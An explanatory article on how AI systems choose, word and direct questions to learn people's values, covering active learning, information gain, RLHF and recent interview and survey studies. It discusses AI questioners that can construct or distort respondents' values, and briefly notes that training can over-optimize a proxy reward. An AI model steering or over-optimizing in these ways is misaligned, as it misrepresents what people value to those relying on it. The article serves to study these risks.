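# Risks when AI systems choose which value questions to ask people

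## How AI systems learn people's values by asking questions

Preference elicitation means learning what people prefer or value by asking them questions. Economists, market researchers and pollsters have done this for decades with questionnaires written by people. Developers of AI systems now do it too, because software that makes decisions affecting people needs information about what those people want. Increasingly, the AI system itself chooses the next question, words it, or chooses who will answer it. This saves people a lot of work, but each of these choices can change the answers, which developers then treat as people's values.

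In one hypothetical case, a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life. Boerstler and colleagues asked lay people which of these patients should get the kidney. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) use the case in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* to explain how software can learn moral views from such choices. A hospital could use an AI system that learns this way. The system would ask people to make similar comparisons, estimate what they think matters, and help rank real patients accordingly.

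### One round of questions

The AI system is the questioner, and the person who answers is the respondent, such as a patient, a paid annotator or a member of the public. A round starts when the questioner chooses a query, which is one question for a respondent. The respondent often has to pick between two options.

If each of the four features could take five values, the hospital could describe 625 different patients and pair them in 195,000 ways. The simplest way to choose which pairs to ask about is to draw them at random. The alternative is active learning, in which the learner uses what it has learned so far to choose each query, typically the one with the highest information gain (the expected drop in its uncertainty about the person's values). Keswani and colleagues explain that researchers use active learning mainly to ask fewer questions, because learning someone's views accurately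 can take many comparisons, which are onerous for the respondent and expensive to collect.

The choice of query also limits what anyone can learn from the answer. Both patients in the example would gain 25 years, so neither answer shows how much the respondent cares about years of life. A respondent who favours Patient A may be concerned about the dependents or about the long wait. A second query with equal waiting times would help to separate these explanations, and a questioner that never asked it could go on confusing them.

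The next step is to word the query. The same decision can be described as "Which patient should get the kidney?" or "Which patient should keep waiting?" A programmer can write one wording for everybody, as survey designers do, or a language model can write a new one for each respondent. The model can also turn the entry "elderly dependents: 3" into a sentence about a parent who needs daily care, or follow up on a hesitant reply.

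The hospital then has to decide whose answers count, because transplant surgeons, people on the waiting list and the general public may well disagree about the two patients. It could leave part of that decision to the software too, for instance by letting it send the next question to the people whose answers it predicts will be most useful.

These three choices, of question, wording and respondent, are the ones that can pass from people to the AI system.

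Typed answers are much harder to record than button clicks because the system must decide which category each answer belongs to. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Sepulvado (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 people in a web survey to chatbots that asked them to elaborate and sorted their replies into categories during the conversation. The chatbots sorted the replies moderately well, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, slightly inflated their false positives (assigned categories that did not apply). So a questioner can influence the record even after the respondent has answered in their own words.

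After each answer, the system updates its estimate of the respondent's values and begins another round. Eventually the hospital uses the estimate for its intended purpose, which is to rank patients whom no respondent ever saw. Any error in the estimate will carry over to all of them.

### From an answer to an estimate

The system usually estimates a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. The function, written u, takes a patient's features and returns a score. Using a utility function does not commit anybody to utilitarian ethics. Keswani and colleagues point out that the score can include considerations a utilitarian would ignore, such as a patient's past misbehaviour.

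If people applied their values without error, a respondent would choose Patient A whenever u(A) was greater than u(B). Real respondents hesitate and slip, so the learner also needs a response model, an assumption about how a person's values produce their answers. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the form

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

In a made-up example, a respondent gives 0.02 points for each weekly hour of work, 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.3 for each elderly dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Patient A scores 0.2 + 2.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 4.6, and Patient B scores 0.6 + 2.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 3.3. The difference is 1.3, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.3)), or about 0.79, that this respondent picks Patient A. The probability would be one half if the scores were equal and about 95% if Patient A led by 3 points.

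The learner uses the same calculation to infer the weights from the respondent's answers. Suppose it starts with two equally probable hypotheses about the respondent. Under the first, the weights are those above, and the chance that the respondent picks A is 79%. Under the second, the respondent cares only about work, at 0.05 points an hour, which puts Patient B ahead by 1 point, so the chance of picking A is 27%. If the respondent picks A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises by Bayes' rule from 50% to 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.27), or about 75%, and further answers will change it again.

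The right-hand side of the formula contains only the two utilities, with no term for the wording of the query, the previous query, or who was asking. If a sympathetic sentence about an ailing parent makes people favour Patient A more often, a learner that relies on this model will attribute the change to the weight people place on dependents. A more elaborate response model could account for such effects, but only if its designers knew which ones to include.

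### The same loop in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known application of these ideas, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making ChatGPT's success possible. Developers start with a language model that can already answer users' questions. Annotators compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, commonly through the Bradley–Terry formula, with answers in place of patients. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on tasks whose results a computer can check. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can over-optimize it, which is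 why developers limit how far training can change the model.

The procedure relies on three assumptions, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Position*: each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining many annotators' judgments recovers the true signal where they disagree. Researchers have debated the third at length, because disagreement may reflect real differences in values. The first two have received less attention in AI research, although psychologists and students of public opinion have been collecting evidence against them for sixty years.

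### When there is no settled value to report

In work published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that on several issues the answers correlated only weakly. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion to report. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter is called a non-attitude. According to the research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option. Well-informed people also give them on questions they have not considered before. Most people have never considered who should get a kidney, but a respondent given only two patients to choose between will usually pick one.

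Constructed preferences, which people form while answering a question, are a different problem because they depend on how the question is asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often do not have a complete ranking of options in mind, and instead work out a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. In a classic demonstration, people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher on a numerical scale. In another, people chose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate", though the two phrases mean the same thing. Someone deciding which patient should get a kidney may reason from family duty after reading about Patient A's dependents, but might have reasoned from fairness in queueing if the waiting time had come first.

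The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish random answers from a considered judgment that two options are equally good. A respondent who chooses at random between two patients will pick Patient A half the time, and so will one who has thought hard and considers them equally deserving. The learner assigns the patients equal utilities in both cases, although only the second respondent has expressed a moral view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that variable answers can be informative, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that a developer can reasonably train on. But they object that the same interpretation is applied to people who have no preference and to people whose answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

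They do not conclude that all elicited preferences are empty. A real preference tends to stay the same over time and under equivalent wordings, predict what the person actually does, and fit with the person's related attitudes. Many RLHF comparisons probably meet this standard, particularly where one answer is clearly better than the other. Answers to questions about contested values are less likely to meet it. Keswani and colleagues note that a person's first few choices in moral dilemmas can look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators was enough to reverse some majority judgments of harm. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded to collect public input on AI also reported that opinion changed often, even from day to day. Some of that change may have been people learning or reconsidering, but a single round of questions cannot show whether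 it was.

A question can reveal a value the respondent already holds, or it can help form one. If the respondent already has a firm view about the two patients, a badly chosen question will mostly fail to reveal it, and a better question can correct the mistake later. If the respondent forms the view while answering, the question is one of its causes. The system may then record a view that a different question would never have produced, and the respondent may sincerely endorse it.

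### Who chooses the questions in current exercises

In 2025 and 2026, several organisations used AI to ask people about their values and hopes. Staff set the topics and decided how to recruit respondents, but the organisations differed in how much of the questioning they left to the AI.

Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of its Claude model that conducts interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, and tried it on 1,250 professionals. Researchers set the goals and gave the tool their hypotheses about each group. The tool drafted specific questions and a planned order, the researchers edited the plan with it, and the tool then adapted each interview as it went along. The researchers could therefore check the main questions in advance, but not the follow-ups. Giving the tool the hypotheses carries a risk familiar from human interviewing, because an interviewer who knows what the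 researchers expect may probe harder in that direction.

Anthropic then used the tool in a much larger study, interviewing 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025. Everyone was asked the same set of questions, and the AI adapted its follow-ups to each reply. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that many interviewees first talked about productivity, then named other priorities when asked what they hoped productivity would make possible. For example, a wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family. The follow-ups may have revealed the values behind people's first answers, but they may also have led people to construct new ones, since asking for a deeper hope invites people to supply one.

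Anthropic acknowledges two other possible distortions. The respondents were active users who already found Claude worth using, and the interview asked for positive visions before concerns, which may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and concerns. The company argues that question order cannot explain everything. People who mentioned a benefit were more likely than others to mention the matching harm, but the strength of this link ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times across five topics, and Anthropic argues that an effect of the interview's structure should have been roughly uniform. This is a fair argument, but it leaves open how much question order contributed to each figure.

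A conventional survey from the same months suggests how much the method might matter. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov ask 51,993 Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. The interviews asked people what AI would do "for you" if they could wave a magic wand, and the largest category of answers was professional excellence, at 19%. Only 9% of interviewees fell under societal transformation, the category that covered most hopes for medical progress. However, the survey sampled the American public and allowed three choices, while the interviews sampled Claude users worldwide and Claude sorted each person into a single category. With so many differences, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the questions.

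OpenAI relied less on a model to ask the questions. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI selected the prompts beforehand and generated three of the four answers to represent different realistic opinions. It acknowledges that its selection of prompts shaped the feedback. AI had a larger part in interpreting the results. In one procedure, a reasoning model looked for places where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The model then proposed changes to the Spec and tested which ones brought it closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to ask whether the final proposals matched what they meant. A later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026),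 paired contested prompts with explicit criteria, so that readers can inspect why a crowd preferred an answer as well as which answer it preferred.

Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, ran a project called We the People with the Napolitan Institute, an American polling organisation. For the opening conversation, on freedom and equality, the Napolitan Institute (2025) brought together five people from every congressional district, over 2,400 in all. Participants gave their views in their own words, responded to one another, and then voted on propositions that AI had generated from the conversations. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that over 90% felt the summary represented their opinions. That is encouraging, but people can feel that a summary represents them without noticing which propositions the AI never put to a vote.

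An AI system can also learn about people's values without asking survey-style questions. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat casually with an AI companion for a month, then used the logs to predict their answers to a standard 57-item values questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately well with the participants' own answers once the researchers grouped the items into broader values, but overestimated how much people cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

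## Choosing the question that tells the system most

A system learns little from most questions drawn at random. This matters because human labels (recorded answers, such as "Patient A") are costly to collect, as Zhao and Jun note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026).

In the kidney example, asking about many of the possible pairs of patients would waste a respondent's time. In some pairs, one patient has more dependents, has waited longer and would gain more years of life, so almost everyone would choose that patient. In others, the patients are so similar that the respondent might as well choose at random. For still other pairs, the answers would only repeat what earlier answers had shown. To avoid such pairs, the system needs a way to score a query before anyone answers it.

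### Information gain

The usual score is information gain, or the expected drop in uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, in units called bits. If a respondent has two options and picks one of them with probability p, the entropy of the answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%, and 0 when the answer is certain.

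The most direct way to calculate information gain is to take the entropy of the person's possible values before the answer and subtract the entropy that the system expects to remain afterwards. This is often impractical. The system may be estimating many weights at once, and it would have to repeat the calculation for every possible answer to every candidate query. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used an equivalent formula that needs only the entropies of answers:

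Information gain = H(answer | query, data) − E_values[H(answer | query, values)]

The vertical bar means "given", and "data" stands for the answers so far.

H(answer | query, data) is the system's uncertainty about the respondent's answer. If the system can already predict the answer, this uncertainty is zero and there is no point in asking.

H(answer | query, values) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the system knew the person's values. It is rarely zero, because people make mistakes and find some options almost equally good. Since the system does not know the values, it takes an average, E, over all the sets of values it still considers possible, weighting each set by its probability. The response model supplies the probability of each answer given each set of values.

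The subtraction removes the uncertainty due to the person's own unpredictability. The remaining uncertainty is about the person's values, and an answer can reduce only that part. The best question is therefore one whose answer the system cannot predict now but could predict given the person's values.

Questions that people answer at random show why the subtraction is necessary. Suppose the system asks a person to choose between two patients with identical features. Whatever the person values, they have a 50% chance of picking each patient, so the system's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. Knowing the person's values would not reduce that uncertainty, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

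### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's system assumes a respondent cares about only one feature of the patients and assigns equal probability to four possibilities: dependents, waiting time, hours of work, or years of life gained. Its uncertainty about the respondent's values is 2 bits, because two error-free yes-or-no answers could identify one possibility out of four.

In the original kidney question, Patient A had more dependents and a longer wait, Patient B worked more hours, and both would gain 25 years. A respondent who cared only about years of life would have to choose at random. If Patient B would gain 30 years instead, the four possibilities split evenly. Someone who cares about dependents or waiting picks Patient A, and someone who cares about work or years of life picks Patient B. If respondents never make mistakes, the system has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and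 knowing the respondent's values would remove all of it, so the information gain is 1 bit. The answer eliminates two of the four possibilities, and another question that splits the remaining two will identify the correct one.

Now suppose respondents pick the patient that fits their values only 80% of the time. The two answers are still equally likely overall, so the system's uncertainty about the answer is still 1 bit. But even if it knew the values, an uncertainty of

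−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

would remain. The information gain is 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits. Calculating it the direct way gives the same result. If the respondent picks Patient A, the probabilities for dependents and for waiting time rise from 25% to 40% each, while those for work and for years of life fall to 10% each. The entropy of these four probabilities is 1.72 bits, which is 0.28 less than the original 2.

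| Query | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty if the values were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient is better in every respect, no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The two patients are identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original kidney question, no mistakes | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Patient B would gain 30 years, no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient B would gain 30 years, 80% correct | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

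An error rate of one in five removes almost three quarters of the information. Even if every answer provided the full 0.28 bits, the system would need more than seven answers to learn as much as it would from two error-free ones.

The 80% figure comes from the response model, so a system with a wrong response model will miscalculate how useful its questions are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of active learning for moral preferences depends on such assumptions and on how much people's preferences and answers vary.

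### Rules for choosing the next question

The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means offering two options with nearly equal estimated utilities. Such a question lies close to the decision boundary, which separates the pairs where the system predicts one answer from those where it predicts the other. Researchers also use this rule for language models. *CoAct* (2026) describes a method that sends annotators the pairs of answers for which the model's predicted preference is least certain. It also describes one that selects the prompts on which the model's output has the highest entropy. A hybrid method filters prompts by entropy, then picks pairs by how certain the predicted preference is.

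This rule scores each question only by the system's uncertainty about the answer and does not subtract the respondent's unpredictability. Houlsby and colleagues explain that this does no harm when answers to every question are equally noisy, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But when people choose between two options, their answers are noisiest when the options are nearly equal. A system that follows this rule can therefore keep asking about nearly equal pairs, where people answer almost at random.

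*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it fetches a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, a robot that chooses questions to divide the range in half would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. The paper also proves that volume removal, a popular rule for eliminating as many hypotheses about the person as possible, gives two identical options the highest possible score. Information gain, another rule for choosing questions, gives identical options the lowest score. In simulations and in a study with a real robot, users found the questions selected by information gain easier to answer, and the robot learned faster.

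Houlsby and colleagues propose Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which applies the full formula. The system keeps many possible sets of values, uses each to predict the answer, and asks the question on which confident predictions conflict. If half the sets predict a 90% chance that the answer is Patient A and the other half predict a 10% chance, the average is 50% and the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If every set predicts 50%, the average is also 50%, but the gain is zero.

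A large neural network has too many parameters for an exact calculation, so developers often approximate the possible sets of values with a group of smaller networks. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached 100 small networks to a reward model. The language model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the pair for which the 100 predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

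These systems choose one question at a time, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in ideal conditions, a system that chooses this way needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible sequence to obtain 90% of its information. They also give a rule for when to stop. The designer sets how much information each question must provide to justify asking it, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the system stops when no remaining question would provide enough.

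The system can also choose the form of the answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) simulated robots that could ask a person to approve an action, correct it, demonstrate a better one or compare two alternatives. The robots chose a form based on how informative it had been, how much effort it required and how likely the person was to respond. Anand and Saisubramanian tested this method only in simulation and assumed that any answer a person gave was accurate.

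### How many answers selection saves

Several teams measured these savings in the training of language models in 2026, with conflicting results. Asghari and colleagues reported the largest saving: a Gemma model with nine billion parameters performed as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as it did with 200,000 in ordinary RLHF. Their method selected informative pairs, but it also updated the models after every 64 comparisons, whereas ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons before training the language model. A version that updated continuously but picked pairs at random also did much better than ordinary RLHF, so question selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The team expects a thousandfold saving with a million comparisons, but it extrapolated that figure from curves fitted to much less data.

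The annotators were also simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored each pair of answers, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to sample choices from those scores. The learner assumed the same formula, so its response model was guaranteed to have the right form. Real people might have tired, changed their minds or reacted to the order of the options.

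Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the most uncertain questions can make poor training data. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used different rules to select two of the answers, and asked an AI judge which was better. They then trained a copy of the same model on each rule's comparisons and tested it on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general quality. Random pairs raised the model's average score by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pairs selected purely for uncertainty raised it by only 0.016.

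Two new rules each paired an answer that was probably good with one that was probably bad, and they raised the score by 0.127 and 0.120. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues think a clear difference in quality gives the model a cleaner signal than a small difference between two good answers.

Their result shows that training a capable model differs from learning a person's values. A rule that pairs strong answers with weak ones mostly produces questions whose answers the system can already guess. Those comparisons can still train a language model well, because they show it what to imitate and what to avoid. They would reveal much less about a respondent's view of two patients with strong but conflicting claims to a kidney. When Melikidze and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, the uncertain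 pairs did about as well as random ones, with a small advantage within the margin of error.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent advantage in selecting comparisons over drawing them at random. They used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their selection rule picked prompts on which the model's output had high entropy, then pairs of answers that the model rated very differently. Random pairs from the same pool usually did just as well, and selection made each cycle of questions and training take about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that a modern model has already learned so much, and gives such varied answers, that a random sample contains most of what it needs. Selection did help one fragile model with two billion parameters, which lost much of its general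 ability in some runs with random pairs but stayed stable with selected ones. They tested only one selection method and no model larger than seven billion parameters.

The three studies used different models, selection rules and points of comparison, so their results do not strictly contradict one another. But AI systems supplied all the labels, so none of the teams measured how much selection would reduce the number of human answers needed. Zhao and Jun tested their selection rules on real preference datasets and found that they needed fewer labels than existing methods. Selection can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but a developer cannot assume by how much, especially for moral questions on which people disagree.

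### Targeted questions with explanations

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested question selection with people. They started from the observation that someone showing a robot how to do a task cannot attend to everything at once. A person demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it upright and away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from other people. A standard learner treats this oversight as evidence that distance from people does not matter, and must then use its first questions to correct the mistake.

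Merker and colleagues' method uses the demonstrations to work out which features the person neglected. It discards what the robot learned about those features, keeps what it learned about the rest, and asks a language model which features are probably irrelevant to the task. Almost all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain rule picks questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature is still uncertain and ask them to concentrate on it.

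In simulation, the researchers measured how well the movements that the robot rated highest served the person's true goals. Their method's largest advantage over standard active learning was 30.8%, after four questions on a task where the person had neglected two features. Across 20 configurations, the average advantage was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

They then ran a study in which 12 people each tried four versions of the system. The corrected starting point and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right goals, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found that explanations made the questions easier to answer and the purpose of the questions easier to understand. But they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, or clearly prefer the versions with explanations.

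The study measured how well people could communicate goals that the researchers had given them. Participants were told to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, and they saw examples of good movements before they answered. The researchers could therefore check the robot's conclusions against the goals they had assigned. A hospital that asks people about kidneys has no known answers to check against, and its respondents may still be forming their views.

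Explanations also have a drawback. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, the robot's performance with explanations improved at first and then declined. People who concentrate on a single feature give no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named, and another preferred to weigh all the features personally. If the hospital asked respondents to concentrate on waiting time, it would quickly learn whether they favour patients who have waited longer, but not how many years of waiting they would trade against a dependent child or parent.

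### Letting a language model write the questions

The rules above choose from a list of possible questions or from options that a system has generated. A language model can instead write any question and change direction after each answer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this approach, which they called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They instructed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to ask informative questions that were easy to answer. GPT-4 wrote each question based on the conversation so far, without calculating information gain.

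The experiment involved 388 participants and three domains: which online articles a person would want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which e-mail addresses a website should accept. Each participant spent five minutes giving information in one of several ways. GPT-4 asked some groups open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up cases for others to judge. For example, it asked one person whether stealing bread was ethical "if you can afford to buy it but the store is closed". Another group wrote a short description of their preferences without being asked any questions. Afterwards, the participants judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 used what each person had written to predict those judgments.

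GATE predicted people's judgments better than their own written descriptions did in 6 of 10 settings. On a measure that also rewarded learning quickly, it did better in 7 of 10. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in every setting, although the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small to establish a difference in the moral domain. Participants generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. The groups' later judgments showed no sign that the questions had changed people's views, a result a later section examines.

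One reason for the advantage is that people do not always foresee the cases their rules will have to cover. One participant wrote that an e-mail address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A question about a specific address could have revealed the exception earlier. The same may be true of moral rules, but the experiment was too small to show it. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models playing different people. This worked well for articles and e-mail addresses but failed for moral reasoning, which is a reason to be cautious about using simulated respondents to measure moral elicitation.

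### What an hour-long interview leaves out

A longer conversation does not necessarily solve the problem. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The interviewer asked ten open questions about psychological themes, then three to five follow-ups on anything unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged. Each participant then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, most of which asked them to choose between actions that served competing values. The researchers gave GPT-5 each interview and asked it to predict that person's answers.

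GPT-5 scored 0.400 with the full interview, meaning it was right about 40% of the time, and 0.392 with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407. With only 46 people, the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points from the interview, but not a smaller one.

Adaptive questioning did not help either. Twenty-six of the participants also answered the same four fixed follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. The fixed questions produced somewhat less text, and participants answered them after the dilemmas, so the comparison was not perfectly balanced.

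To find out why the interviews helped so little, the researchers had another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's actual choice from the alternatives. Because a reader who knows the answer can find evidence for it in hindsight, Claude also read the interviews without seeing the answers or the predictions. It found relevant material for 52% of the choices it examined, but the option this material favoured was the person's real choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer was correct 48% of the time. No human checked these judgments, although a second AI model from a different company reached similar conclusions. If they are right, a better predictor than GPT-5 would not have done much better, because the interviews lacked the necessary information.

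The adaptive follow-ups did reveal something about participants' personalities. With them, GPT-5 identified a participant's self-reported Myers–Briggs personality type within two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33%. But the follow-ups revealed almost nothing about participants' decisions. Someone may say that they value both loyalty and honesty, for example, without indicating what they would do if a friend asked them to lie.

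The difference in what the systems had to predict helps explain why Su and colleagues' result differs from GATE's. In GATE, GPT-4 asked participants about stealing bread and then predicted their judgments about stealing bread. Su and colleagues' interviewer asked about a person's life in general, and GPT-5 had to predict choices in unrelated situations. A question can have a high information gain about one thing and none about another. Houlsby and colleagues' formula can account for this by letting a designer score questions only by what they reveal about the quantities of interest. Without such a target, an interviewer may collect a lot of information that is irrelevant to the decision.

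Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the eventual decisions, with questions about what people have done in similar situations. They have not shown that this works yet. Their fixed follow-ups partly took this approach, asking about a forced compromise and about a time when the person broke one of their own rules. On the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas, GPT-5 cited answers to the fixed follow-ups in 59% of its predictions, compared with 38% for the adaptive follow-ups, but its predictions were no more accurate with the fixed ones.

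## When efficient question selection learns the wrong values

An AI system with false assumptions about the respondent can pick unhelpful questions, misread the answers and still become more certain of its conclusions, even though nobody designed it to mislead. Keswani and colleagues examine three assumptions common in active learning: people's preferences stay the same during questioning, the learner's model can represent those preferences, and the answers contain little noise. Research in moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all three when the questions are moral.

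### Simulated respondents who break the assumptions

Keswani and colleagues tested the assumptions on simulated respondents, whose true values they knew. Each respondent had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature of a patient and chose the patient with the higher weighted total. The learner also assumed a weighted total and estimated the weights from 5 to 50 comparisons between patients with 3 to 15 features.

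For each question, one active method selected the pair closest to the learner's current decision boundary, another selected the pair with the highest information gain, and the baseline selected a random pair. The researchers used 50 respondents in each setting and measured how many of 1,000 new choices each method predicted correctly. When all the assumptions held, both active methods beat random questions.

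The researchers then made the respondents change their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some respondents used only one feature from then on. Others went from one feature to all of them, or switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods were ahead of random questions until the change. With five features, the information-gain method usually recovered. When respondents kept only their most important feature after 10 comparisons, it overtook random questions within 10 more, and after a complete switch, within about 20. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Smaller changes did little harm. When respondents kept their four most important features, both active methods regained their lead.

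All three methods still had outdated answers in their data after preferences changed. The active methods also used those answers to choose new questions, so they kept asking the questions that seemed most informative based on the old preferences.

In another set of simulations, the respondents' preferences were stable but did not fit the learner's model. Some respondents followed if-then rules, such as favouring patients above a certain age, whatever their exact age. With few features, the active methods did about as well as random questions or worse, and with many features the information-gain method was only marginally better. Other respondents let one feature affect the importance of another, for example by giving dependents more weight when the patient was young. The active methods still did better than random questions when there were few such interactions, but lost accuracy as the number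 grew. Some respondents also used features that were unavailable to the learner. As the number of missing features grew, every method became less accurate and the active methods gained less from choosing their questions.

The effect of noise depended on its source. In one version, respondents calculated the two totals correctly and then made random errors, which mostly changed their answers when the totals were close. When these errors were large, the information-gain method still beat random questions, but the decision-boundary method lost its advantage. This is consistent with the formula for information gain, which subtracts the respondent's own unpredictability. In the other version, the weights varied around an average from question to question, so a respondent might care a lot about dependents in one comparison and much less in the next. Both active methods then did about as well as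 random questions at almost every noise level.

Active learning is still useful when preferences change little, when the model is approximately right, or when people make mistakes in applying stable values. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight if preferences are likely to settle with experience, and letting the learner consider several forms of model. To choose between these remedies, a developer has to know whether changing preferences or the wrong form of model is the more likely problem.

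### How often people change their answers

The simulations drew on data from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked participants to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

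On easy comparisons, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial ones, they departed from their usual choice in roughly 10–18% of cases. In one controversial comparison from the larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and the average participant departed from their usual choice in about 14% of the repetitions. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six repeated comparisons.

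People's inconsistent answers do not seem to come from carelessness. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when a window asked them to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The inconsistent answers were concentrated in comparisons where a person's estimated scores for the two patients were close. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these difficult comparisons are also the most informative about a person's decision boundary. A system that selects informative questions will therefore often collect the answers people are least likely to repeat.

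The simulations suggest that a learner using information gain could still work if people wavered only on close calls. But Boerstler and colleagues also found signs that people weighed the features differently on different days. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Models fitted to a rule that never changed matched on 89%, so the limited data in each session explain only part of the mismatch between models of the same person.

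In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions. These participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time on average, a range similar to the earlier study's. They changed their answers more often when the comparisons required more trade-offs. Some came to rely on fewer features, much like the simulated respondents who simplified their preferences, while others seemed to vary at random. Models made 5–16% more errors in predicting the most unstable participants than the most stable ones, and the errors for the unstable group increased over time.

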